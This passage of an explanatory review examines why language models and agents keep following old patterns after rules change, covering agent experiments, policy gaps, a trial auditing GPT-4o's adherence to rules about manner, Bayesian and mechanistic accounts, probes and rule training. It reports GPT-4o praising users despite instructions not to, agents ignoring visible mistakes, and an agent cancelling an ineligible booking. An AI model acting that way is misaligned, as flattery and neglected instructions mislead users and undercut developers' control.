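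A reminder next to the request adds work and does not always help. When the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction raised the average number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text they had to read by 40 per cent, with no gain in success. The reminder also depends on the documentation containing the answer. In another set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as 1 to 4 for priority, but not which end was highest. Every agent told in the final message to check the documentation did so, but only 25 per cent succeeded, compared with 23 per cent without the instruction.

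Those agents had a better reason to follow the old rule. The user had explained what the numbers meant in the earlier task, and no text mentioned the change. Relying on that explanation was sensible, although an agent could still have discovered the problem by inspecting the result.

### Correcting the result afterwards

When agents had full documentation, telling them to read back the stored result and fix any mismatch raised their success rate to 91 per cent. It hardly affected their first attempts, 84 per cent of which still used the old form. The agents then saw, for example, that a meeting had no participants, consulted the documentation and tried again. They made 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents whose experience was up to date. With incomplete documentation, the instruction raised the success rate from 23 to 69 per cent, and the agents made 10.6 calls per task.

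The read-back instruction apparently worked from the system prompt, where the instruction to check the documentation had failed, so whether an agent follows an instruction depends on more than its position. Perhaps reading the documentation once counts as completing that instruction, whereas each new request produces a new result to inspect. The agents' earlier work may also have helped, since it would have contained an example of the checking step.

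Agents copy steps such as read-backs from earlier tasks. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's earlier task with a handwritten one that included a read-back, 84 per cent of agents also read back the final result, and 88 per cent succeeded. When the handwritten task had no read-back, 58 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of agents that had done the earlier task themselves. Experiments that plant conversation turns, such as Camassa and Shiller's, may therefore give different failure rates from conversations that a model produced itself.

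A service can also make checking easier by returning the stored record after each request. This raised success from 45 to 79 per cent without any instruction. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, however, the agent received a record that showed the mistake and did nothing about it.

### When the written policy differs from the intended one

An assistant can also seem to ignore a rule that its instructions don't contain. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose written policy offers compensation if a customer complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel" the booking. The airline means to compensate anyone with a delayed flight who meets its other conditions. An agent that follows the text will deny compensation to a customer who wants to keep the booking.

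Choi and colleagues treat a policy as a function that permits or denies an action a in a situation σ. If π_spec is the policy as written and π_req is the policy the company requires, the gap between them is the set of conflict cases, the pairs (σ, a) for which π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a). In every such case, an agent that follows its instructions perfectly will do the wrong thing.

The researchers tested agents on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. "Gap tasks" in the table are the 30 tasks they wrote to expose such differences.

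| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks, written policy | Gap tasks, written policy | Gap tasks, with PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 66% | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 62% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shop | 82% | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shop | 87% | 47% | 78% |

The low scores in the middle column don't measure how often gaps cause trouble in practice. Choi and colleagues built the gap tasks from tasks that four leading models had consistently failed, and both models in the table were among the four. They also took the "intended" policies from places where an existing test's answer key disagreed with its written policy, and other researchers had treated those disagreements as errors in the key. In one case, the written policy allowed refunds to insured customers who cancelled for health or weather reasons, but the key also allowed a refund for a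 "change of plans", which a human employee following the written policy would have refused.

PolicyBank is a method for closing the gap through feedback. After each task, a second model reviews what the agent did, reads a developer's comment, and revises a set of notes on when each action is allowed. For Gemini 3 Pro on the airline tasks, success rose from 1 per cent to 31 per cent with only a pass or fail result, to 74 per cent with an explanation of what the agent should have done, and to 90 per cent when the researchers supplied an exact clarification of the policy.

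The last figure is strong evidence against a general inability to follow revised rules. Given the precise rule, the agent did better on the gap tasks than on the ordinary airline tasks, where it scored 68 per cent, although some of the gap tasks were simplified, which makes the comparison a little generous. A vaguer correction leaves the agent to work out how far the new rule extends, and it can get that wrong. After one comment about the insurance refunds, the notes became too permissive, and the agent cancelled a booking for a customer who wasn't eligible. A further comment led the second model to distinguish unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones.

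### Instructions about manner in a randomised trial

Companies and researchers also give assistants rules about how to behave, such as not to flatter the user. From the first message, these rules compete with habits the assistant learned in training. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examines how well an agent built on GPT-4o followed such rules in a 2025 randomised trial. The agent guided people through four days of reflection on their careers, while a comparison group answered similar questions in an online form. The researchers classified all 17,930 messages in the agent's conversations with 185 participants, using language models they had first checked against human coders.

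The trial ran twice, with a different system prompt each time:

| | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Be concise | 24% of replies within two sentences | One or two sentences | 72% within two sentences |
| Praise | Don't overdo it | Praise or reassurance in 84% of replies | Don't be overly agreeable or validate everything | 52% |
| Challenge | No instruction | 1.1% of replies | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
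| Questions | One at a time | Several in 39% of replies | No limit | Several in 42% |

The first group were students and the second was a national sample, so the participants may account for some of the differences between the columns. The change in length is still hard to attribute to them alone, since only the second prompt set a two-sentence limit. The agent also delivered its scripted ending in 98 per cent of the second group's sessions.

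Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that someone could check by reading the text, and neglected those about manner. But it also broke rules that were easy to check. The first prompt asked for one question at a time, yet four in ten replies contained several. It also required at least 15 responses from the participant in each session, but only 7 per cent of sessions reached that number. Even compliance with the two-sentence limit fell from 82 per cent early in a session to 62 per cent after the fifteenth turn.

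The finding on praise depends on how one reads the instruction. The agent's praise rate under the second prompt was 51.7 per cent, but an agent told not to "automatically validate everything" may still validate some things. The rate was about a third when brief openers such as "Great" were excluded. The agent's praise hardly depended on what people had written, which is better evidence that it neglected the instruction. It praised them about half the time whether they were exploring an option, describing a difficulty or replying in a few words, and somewhat more often when they had committed to a plan.

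The result on challenge is starker, because adding the instruction made no visible difference. More than half of the participants in the second group were never challenged. But the researchers counted a reply as a challenge only if the agent raised a doubt that the participant hadn't mentioned, and a searching question about the person's own doubts might also satisfy a prompt that asks for "gently challenging" questions. The two human coders also agreed least on this category.

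The agent's neglect of the rules had no detectable effect on the participants. The amount of praise they received didn't predict how they felt that evening or at the end of the study, but how often the agent demanded a decision did. The activities called for participants to settle on a goal, an obstacle or a next step, and when they hesitated, the agent almost always asked again. People who received more of these demands ended with more doubts about their careers, even after the researchers allowed for their doubts at the start. The demands were the behaviour most closely associated with a bad outcome, and the agent was following its prompt when it made them. They may not have caused the doubt, though, because undecided people would have attracted more of them.

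Nepal and colleagues suggest replacing instructions about manner with limits that can be checked by counting, such as no more than one phrase of praise per reply and none in a reply that asks for a decision. They haven't tested whether a model would follow these limits better, but a developer could at least see when it broke one. They also propose a second model whose only task is to raise one counterargument per session.

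The audit measured GPT-4o's behavior, not how it interpreted its instructions. Researchers could give the model some of its own replies and ask it to mark any that were overly agreeable. If it marked the same ones as the human coders, misunderstanding the phrase would be unlikely to explain why it wrote them.

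## Why the old pattern wins: theory, internal measurements and training studies

When Xu and colleagues' agents wrote "attendees" even though the calendar's current definition listed "guests", both names were in the context and only one could go into the request. One way to describe this is that training or earlier turns make the old rule more probable at first, and the new text then shifts the probabilities.

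This account goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), it was the first work to interpret *in-context learning* as a form of Bayesian inference. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its context without any change to its weights. In the paper's example, a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to give nationalities.

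Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document has an underlying *concept*, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model predicts the next word better once it has inferred the concept, so training rewards it for doing so. Given a prompt, such a model weighs each concept by how common it was in training and how well it fits the text, then averages the concepts' predictions. With only two candidate rules, the weighing comes down to one line:

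log [P(new | context) / P(old | context)] = log [P(new) / P(old)] + log [P(context | new) / P(context | old)]

The first term on the right is the *prior*, which measures how strongly training favours one rule over the other before the conversation starts. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better the context fits one rule than the other.

### A worked example

Suppose training favours the ordinary order of operations over left-to-right calculation by 99 to 1. Suppose also that the user's notice is 1,000 times as likely to appear in a text that goes on to calculate from left to right as in one that doesn't. Both numbers are invented. The odds for the new rule are then 1,000/99, or about 10 to 1. If some later turns use the ordinary order, and each halves the odds, the new rule soon loses its lead:

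| Context | Odds, new to old | Probability of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0.01 | 1% |
| Notice | 10.1 | 91% |
| Notice and one contrary turn | 5.1 | 83% |
| Notice and two contrary turns | 2.5 | 72% |
| Notice and three contrary turns | 1.3 | 56% |
| Notice and four contrary turns | 0.6 | 39% |

A model that followed the new rule 91 per cent of the time would usually get a single sum right, but it would have only a 15 per cent chance of getting twenty independent sums all right (0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.15). A user could therefore see one correct answer, conclude that the model had adopted the rule, and still find mistakes in a long table.

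Predicting answers from these probabilities also requires assuming that the model picks each answer at random in proportion to its probability. Xie and colleagues instead analyse a predictor that always gives the most probable answer. It would always follow the new rule when that rule's answer has a probability of 91 per cent, and never when it has 39 per cent. Answers within a conversation also aren't independent. An answer under the old rule becomes evidence against the new rule for the next question, while a correct answer supports it, so one conversation may go mostly right and another mostly wrong.

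The account also gives a reason why a vague notice helps so little. Suppose the user writes only that the method of calculation has changed, and fifty new methods are equally plausible. If this notice also carries a factor of 1,000, the probability that the method has changed is again 91 per cent. But each new method gets less than 2 per cent, while the old one keeps 9 per cent and remains the most likely single method. A model that continued with the most likely method would therefore use the old one, despite the 91 per cent probability that it was out of date.

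Contrary turns may count for less as they accumulate. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) modelled the evidence from N examples as growing with N^(1−α) rather than with N, and found that models' switches from one behaviour to another followed the predicted S-shaped curve. If α were one half, it would take sixteen contrary turns, not four, to bring the example down to 39 per cent. *Activation steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal state, also moved the curve. Steering towards a behaviour had much the same effect as supplying more examples of it.

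These results and Xie and colleagues' theory concern examples, and a stated rule is a different kind of evidence. Xie and colleagues' proof also assumes that the model learned the right concept in training. If a rule has a prior probability of zero, nothing the user writes can raise it. The proof further requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the model loses because the prompt strings together unrelated sentences, which ordinary documents don't do.

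The account also has trouble explaining why a rule's position matters, because factors have the same product in any order. If a statement of the rule always contributed a factor of 1,000, its position shouldn't matter, yet Xu and colleagues' agents did far better with the documentation in the user's final message than in the system prompt. A defender could plausibly reply that the latest message is better evidence of what the user wants now, so it deserves a larger factor. But someone who chooses the factor after seeing the result could explain any result, so a real test has to fix the ideal answer in advance.

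### A test against the ideal answer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, built a task small enough that the ideal answer can be calculated exactly. Each of 16 numbered inputs has a label of 0 or 1, and 8 per cent of the labels are flipped at random. The familiar kind of rule is a threshold, where every input from some number upwards is labelled 1. The unfamiliar kind is an interval, where the labels return to 0 above a second number.

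In one sequence, a threshold at 4 fits every observation except two, both of input 15 with the label 0. Input 15 might be an isolated exception, in which case input 16 should have the label 1. Or the rule might be an interval ending at 14, in which case input 16 should have the label 0. The exact calculation gives the interval a probability of 71 per cent and the exception 21 per cent.

Li and colleagues measured how strongly models respond to such evidence by making pairs of sequences that fit every threshold equally well but differ in how well an interval explains the anomalies. They divided the change in the model's log odds by the change in the ideal reasoner's. A ratio of 1 means the model updated as much as it should have, and 0 means it didn't update.

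With three anomalous inputs, 14 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.09 and 0.43. An ideal reasoner would have scored above 0.80 even if its initial belief in intervals had been only 0.5 per cent. Li and colleagues drew 126 curves, one for each combination of model, context and wording, and none matched an ideal reasoner with any prior they considered. A strong prior for the familiar rule therefore doesn't explain the models' weak response, although it is the obvious explanation within the account.

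If a model in the worked example took in only 43 per cent of the notice's evidence, on the log scale, the factor of 1,000 would shrink to about 20, and the probability of the new rule would fall from 91 per cent to 16. However, the experiment does not show that models discount a plainly stated rule this heavily, because its models had to infer the interval from labels.

Evidence for an interval should change predictions above its upper end but not those well below it. The models' predictions shifted in both regions, with no jump at the boundary, so the models responded to the old rule's failures without adopting the rule that would explain them.

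Small transformers that Li and colleagues trained on the task behaved much more like the ideal reasoner. When the researchers trained some of these further without any interval sequences, the prior implied by their predictions fell from 25 per cent to about one in 25 million, and they recognised intervals later by the amount that this prior predicts. So transformers can do this kind of inference, and the account describes these small networks well, but it describes the general-purpose language models poorly. However, Li and colleagues varied only the ideal reasoner's prior. A model might respond weakly because it expects more noise or considers many other kinds of rule, and the comparison does not account for either possibility.

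A second part of the experiment tested the models' decisions separately from their predictions. The models could pay to switch to a forecasting tool that allowed for intervals. Whether switching was worthwhile depended on the evidence, the price and the number of rounds left, so keeping the simpler tool was sometimes correct even when an interval was the better explanation. At the points where switching was worthwhile, the models' own predictions had moved towards the interval rule 53 to 65 per cent of the time, yet ten of the 13 models never switched at those points. A full written description of the process, including both kinds of rule, made most models more willing to switch, but the increase was no larger when the evidence favoured an interval.

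Three models could write out their reasoning first. When the prompt also stated the expected gain from switching, all three weighed it against the price and the remaining rounds in roughly the ideal proportions. Without that figure, only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning within the limit, and it didn't work out the gain. The evidence had affected its predictions, but it couldn't use that evidence to decide whether to switch.

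### How context and stored associations compete

The probability account describes the outcome but not how a network produces it. A transformer represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to these numbers instead of replacing them. Some additions come from *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Others come from feed-forward layers (MLPs), which process each position separately and hold many of the associations learned in training.

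Suppose a shop's assistant has told several customers that the refund limit is 14 days, then receives a notice that it is now 30, and is about to give the number to the next customer. In simplified form, the competition runs as follows:

1. The words "refund limit" call up stored associations, and the MLPs add numbers that favour common limits, perhaps including 14.
2. Some attention heads find the notice and add numbers that favour 30.
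3. Other heads, called *induction heads*, find earlier places where similar text occurred and favour whatever came next, which in the assistant's past replies was 14.
4. The last layer converts the total into a score for every possible next word, and the scores into probabilities.

The notice adds to the score for the answer 30 but doesn't delete anything, so the model still answers 14 if the other contributions are larger.

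Researchers study each contribution by removing it. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a study of conflicts between context and memory, switches off MLPs in some runs and in others blocks attention to the passage that supplies the new information, up to a chosen layer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) applies similar methods to contradictions within the training data, where the model is given no notice of a change. A model could have this problem with refund limits too, since they differ between shops.

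Yu and colleagues reported in 2023 that some attention heads promote the context and others promote memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later experiments, on a benchmark called ParaConflict, in which heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Intervening on several heads at once also didn't produce the sum of their separate effects. If roles shift like this, developers can't rely on turning down a fixed set of memory heads.

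The strength of the stored association does matter. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined cases where the model's trained answer competed with the context, for example because the model had already committed to that answer. A Llama model followed the context 85 per cent of the time when its stored knowledge was least certain and 54 per cent when it was most certain, and the other four models showed the same trend. This is consistent with a stronger prior taking more evidence to overcome.

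*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the best predictor of a context failing to persuade a model was that the fact was changeable, meaning that it varies over time or that people dispute it. This is surprising, because a model should have seen several versions of a changeable fact in training, which should make any one of them easier to override. Refund limits and field names are changeable in this sense. The models may have learned to give little weight to any single claim about such facts, but the finding doesn't establish that.

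### Rules that the model can't copy

Most of this research uses facts. If a passage gives a new capital for a country, a model can answer correctly by copying the name. Under the left-to-right rule, the answer to 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, but the notice doesn't contain that number, so attending to the right sentence isn't enough to produce the answer.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a task that distinguishes copying an example from applying a definition. Each prompt assigns endings to four words, such as "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and then shows three of the four combinations on made-up nouns, including "big one zud = zud-or-um". The model must complete the fourth, "big many wug". The definitions give "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt,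 so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied form, eight clearly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size didn't determine the result, since Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. Yang and colleagues then blocked the models' attention to one part of the prompt at a time as they answered. Blocking the ending "-um" in the nearest example had the largest effect in models that copied, while blocking the word "many" in the question had the largest effect in models that applied the definitions.

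The copying models used the question to choose which form to copy. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of the requested word with one from a prompt for the other value, the models switched to the corresponding form, provided that it already appeared among the examples. If it didn't, the Pythia models had to put together a new form, which they rarely did.

Saved copies of one model, OLMo-2-7B, show the order in which these abilities developed. The question overtook the nearest example as the main influence on the answer after between 336 and 630 billion tokens of training. When the model had to choose among the four combinations, its accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it reliably wrote the missing form without options at about 3.6 trillion. For a long stretch, the question had the most influence but the answers were still wrong, so a test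 of answers alone would have missed the improvement.

### What a probe can read

Some researchers look for a rule or fact inside a model by using a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recover that information from the model's internal numbers. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used probes in a medical setting where no rule had changed. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B and instructed it to recommend what to do. In 144 of the cases, there was a hazard that called for action.

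The best probe separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 per cent, but the model's written answers identified only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. They subtract the share of hazards the model caught from the probe's AUROC, but only the share caught depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96 per cent of all 400 cases correctly, while the model's written answers were correct in 70 per cent by the researchers' count.

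The count was too strict because the program searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed the same advice in other words, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A recount with a better program showed that the model had caught 72.9 per cent of the 144 hazards and missed 39.

The probe's score also overstates what the model had inferred. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that only distinguished the physician's cases from patients' messages would reach an AUROC of about 83 per cent. The probe already scored 96 per cent on the first layer's output, before most of the model's processing, which suggests that much of its score came from vocabulary and style. Testing the probe on the physician's cases alone would remove the difference in source.

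Even a fair probe would not show whether the model uses the information that the probe decodes. The probe is a second classifier that learned from the physicians' labels which combinations of numbers to look for. A model that has read "calculate strictly from left to right" will carry traces of those words in its internal state, and a probe could probably detect them whether or not they affected the answer. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

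Basu and colleagues tried several such changes. They split the model's internal state into thousands of features, found 3,695 associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. This changed none of the model's answers. They also shifted the state in the direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. A small shift made the model catch 5 of the 79 hazards it had missed and miss 5 of the 65 it had caught, no better than a shift in a random direction. With a shift ten times as large, the model caught 19 of the hazards it had missed and missed 4 of those it had caught.

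The last result is some evidence that this direction influences the answers, but three quarters of the errors remained. Basu and colleagues infer that the model has nearly complete knowledge and fails to act on it. But the results would be the same if the probe had picked up clues the model doesn't use in its recommendations. Li and colleagues' experiment better supports a real split between information and action, because the evidence there changed the predictions the model itself gave but not its decisions.

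### Writing a rule into the weights

If a model follows a trained pattern instead of a stated rule, developers can try to train the rule into the model too. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) compares two ways of doing this with Qwen3-8B, which had to judge whether new sets of three whole numbers satisfied a rule. One method trained the model repeatedly on the sentence that stated the rule. The other had the model judge fresh examples with the rule in its prompt, then trained it to give the same judgements without the rule in the prompt. The table gives the AUROC on new cases, where 0.50 is chance.

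| Training material | Baseline | With the rule in the prompt | After training, no rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence stating the rule | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| The model's own judgements | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Correct judgements | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

After ordinary training on the sentence, the model recited the rule perfectly but applied it no better than chance. It could apply the rule quite well when the sentence was in its prompt, so the rule wasn't too hard for it. Training had made the model likely to produce the sentence, but not to make the judgements that follow from it.

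However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on sentences rather than judgements, because one method repeated a single statement while the other used many different examples. Saka's tests with isolated facts suggest that repetition ties what a model learns to a particular format. After similar training on 100 facts, a larger Qwen model answered 78 per cent of reworded questions in the same bare question-and-answer layout, but only 30 per cent in a chat layout. With the fact in its prompt, it answered 80 per cent of the chat questions. Varied restatements of the rule, or worked explanations without any test-like judgements, might have done better than the one sentence.

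Training the rule in can also make other rules harder to follow. Heavy training on correct judgements brought Qwen3-8B to 0.995 on the trained rule, but its score on a different rule, stated in the prompt, fell from 0.77 to 0.59. Lighter training brought it to 0.83 on the trained rule, almost as good as having that rule in the prompt, and lowered the other score only from 0.82 to 0.81. The larger drop may mean that the trained rule had itself become an old pattern the model fell back on, or that the training had damaged instruction-following in general. Saka could have distinguished these explanations by checking whether the model's wrong answers on the second rule matched the answers the trained rule would give.

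Real policies contain many rules, and a model has to find the ones that apply. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a shop's 30 discount rules, such as 15 per cent off for senior citizens who spend at least $50. The method splits the rules into separate statements and generates thousands of practice purchases from only three examples. It selects the rules that apply to each purchase and gives the model only those to write a solution with. It then trains the model to produce the same solution without the rules.

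The trained model calculated 36 per cent of final prices correctly. The figure was 30 per cent when the practice solutions came from a model that was shown all 30 rules at once, and 3 per cent when training used only the three examples. Showing all the rules at once still gave worse results when the practice purchases came from the same source as the test (27 per cent, against 34 for Asawa and colleagues' method with the same amount of data). Irrelevant rules apparently led to worse solutions, which the model then learned from. The trained model also did 38 per cent better, in relative terms, than the original model with the full list of rules in its prompt.

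The model still got nearly two thirds of the prices wrong. A competing habit is an unlikely reason, because the discounts were invented and contradicted nothing it had learned. Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5 per cent right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4 per cent after the training. A model that can't apply rules when it reads them can't produce good solutions of its own to learn from.

Both of these methods teach a model particular rules, so a developer would have to repeat them after every change. Yang and colleagues tried to train a more general habit of following whatever the prompt defines. They had a language model rewrite real documents as short exercises. Each exercise defined a label, term or rule and included a question that could be answered only by using the definition. They trained one copy of SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises and another on the original documents, then tested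 both on classification tasks with made-up labels. The exercises improved accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on a set of questions called TREC, 17.2 on DBpedia and 3.7 on Yahoo. Accuracy also rose on all three when the researchers swapped the meanings of the ordinary labels, so the benefit extended to definitions that contradict training.

The exercises did not help with the word-ending task. For that, the model needed documents that defined endings and then included questions that required them. When such documents made up 3 per cent of further training, the probability of the copied form, relative to the correct one, fell from 82 per cent to nearly zero, and the model learned to write the missing forms. Passages that contained definitions but no questions had no such effect, even after a billion tokens. Each kind of practice mainly improved the skill it exercised.

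### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Weakening a model's tendency to copy the old answer is not always enough to produce the new one. Yang and colleagues penalised the ten attention heads in SmolLM2-360M that most favoured the copied ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the model never wrote the correct form. This small model lacked a way to construct the correct form and had used the copied one in its place. Xu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, could produce the right answer, and did so when the documentation came with the request, but in other conditions they gave the old one. More practice would help with the first kind of failure, while better placement of the rule can be enough to fix the second.

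The training results also bear on whether models fail these tests because they lack a general capacity for control, like the one psychologists propose for the card-sorting task. Practice in following redefined labels did not help with redefined endings, though it should have if it had strengthened a single capacity of that kind.

The evidence does much less to distinguish the probability account from the account in terms of heads and layers, and both may be true. In a transformer, the log odds between two possible next words equal the difference between their scores in the last layer. A notice that "adds evidence" for 30 in the first account therefore adds to the score of 30 in the second. A gradual switch from one rule to the other is consistent with both accounts.

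Under the probability account, the notice of a stated rule should multiply a model's odds of a left-to-right answer by about the same factor whether an expression's ordinary answer is deeply familiar or rare. Researchers could test this directly by measuring those odds on many expressions of both kinds, with and without the notice. If the factor were about constant, the strength of the old habit would explain the failures on familiar sums. If it were smaller on those sums, the habit would be interfering with the model's use of the notice, and a strong prior would not fully explain the failures. Li and colleagues' results point towards interference, but only for rules that models had to infer, and only in models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

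## Tests that compare explaining a rule with applying it

Language models also misapply rules that nobody has changed. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, and it seemed to recognise this when asked. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

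The argument starts with why exams work for people. Out of endless possible poems, a teacher needs to ask about only a few to test whether someone understands haikus, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake every time, so one well-chosen question will expose it. Language models may have misunderstandings that people never have, and questions designed to catch human mistakes can miss them.

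As a simplified illustration, suppose people made only two mistakes about haikus, the 5-8-5 mistake and the belief that any three-line poem counts:

| Who is answering | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 4-6-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who understands haikus | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Someone who believes in 5-8-5 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Someone who accepts any three lines | accepts | accepts | accepts |
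| A model with a non-human mistake | accepts | rejects | accepts |

A person who rejects the 5-8-5 poem must understand the rule, since either human mistake would lead them to accept it. The model in the last row also rejects that poem but accepts a 4-6-4 one, perhaps because it checks only that no line is too long.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of questions for which f\* is the only interpretation in F_h that answers every question correctly. In the table, the 5-8-5 poem alone is a keystone set. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on S but differs from it elsewhere.

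An exam designed for people therefore also works for models if both have the same set of possible interpretations. But testers still need to know which mistakes people make and whether the exam's questions catch them all, and they can't learn this from the definitions.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

The researchers chose 32 concepts (12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases) and used a correct definition as the keystone for each. Seven models defined every concept, and 94.2 per cent of their definitions were correct. The models then classified examples, generated their own examples under extra conditions, and edited examples to make them fit or not fit the concept.

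The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong on concepts it had defined correctly. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors so that guessing on a yes-or-no question would give a rate of 1. The models actually got about 28 per cent of the classifications wrong. The table shows all three rates without the doubling.

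| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Doubling the error rate corrects for lucky guesses. A model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would get a quarter of them wrong, and doubling that gives the half it didn't know. But reading 0.55 as an error rate would make classifying look like the models' worst task, when they made the fewest errors there.

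A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. But its own table understates the rates for generating and editing, giving 20 per cent for both instead of 40, because it halves them even though they had not been doubled.

### Mistakes that may have other causes

Some of the tasks required more than understanding the concept. In the game theory part, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 18 per cent of classifications wrong but failed every generation task. One generation task was to write a three-by-three payoff table with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse.) A model or a student could know what Pareto optimality is and still fail to construct that table.

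Some prompts apparently asked for a symmetric game in which no number appeared twice across both players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because two players who choose the same action in a symmetric game receive the same payoff. The problem hardly affects the overall result, since symmetric games account for at most 7 of the 224 generated answers.

The labels for psychological biases are also open to doubt. Models had to judge whether Reddit posts showed a bias such as naive cynicism, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. A model might disagree with them because it misunderstood the bias or because it formed a different impression of the writer. Models got 31 to 41 per cent of these classifications wrong, compared with 9 to 27 per cent in game theory, where the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The overall editing rate is weak evidence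 about biases or literature, because 630 of the 791 edited answers came from game theory.

### Whether a definition is a fair keystone

The LessWrong post also objects to using definitions as keystones, because students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it. It adds that it would have been better to give people the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues say no human would give GPT-4o's combination of answers about ABAB, and they offer examples of model errors that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. But they selected those examples, which therefore don't show how often people would fail the full set of tasks.

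Psychologists have found similar gaps in people. In Duncan's experiments on goal neglect, some adults could explain an instruction that they repeatedly ignored. This weakens the claim that people who can explain a rule correctly will always apply it correctly, though the gap in models is still real.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the criticism, acknowledging that a teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it. They therefore also tried a stricter keystone, a correct definition plus several correct classifications, and found that it was only modestly better at predicting later success. But success meant answering ten further questions correctly. A model with a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so occasional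 slips could explain some of the weak result.

Under the framework, any wrong answer counts as a difference between f and f\*, even if it is only a slip. A potemkin rate of 0.40 could come from a model that always fails on 40 per cent of the concepts, or from one that fails unpredictably on 40 per cent of the questions about every concept. Asking about the same concept repeatedly would help to distinguish the two cases.

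### Models that reject their own examples

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept. They asked nine models to write five true and five false examples of each concept, and in a separate prompt asked each model whether each example it had written was an instance of the concept. They call it *incoherence* when a model's answer contradicts whether it wrote the example as true or false.

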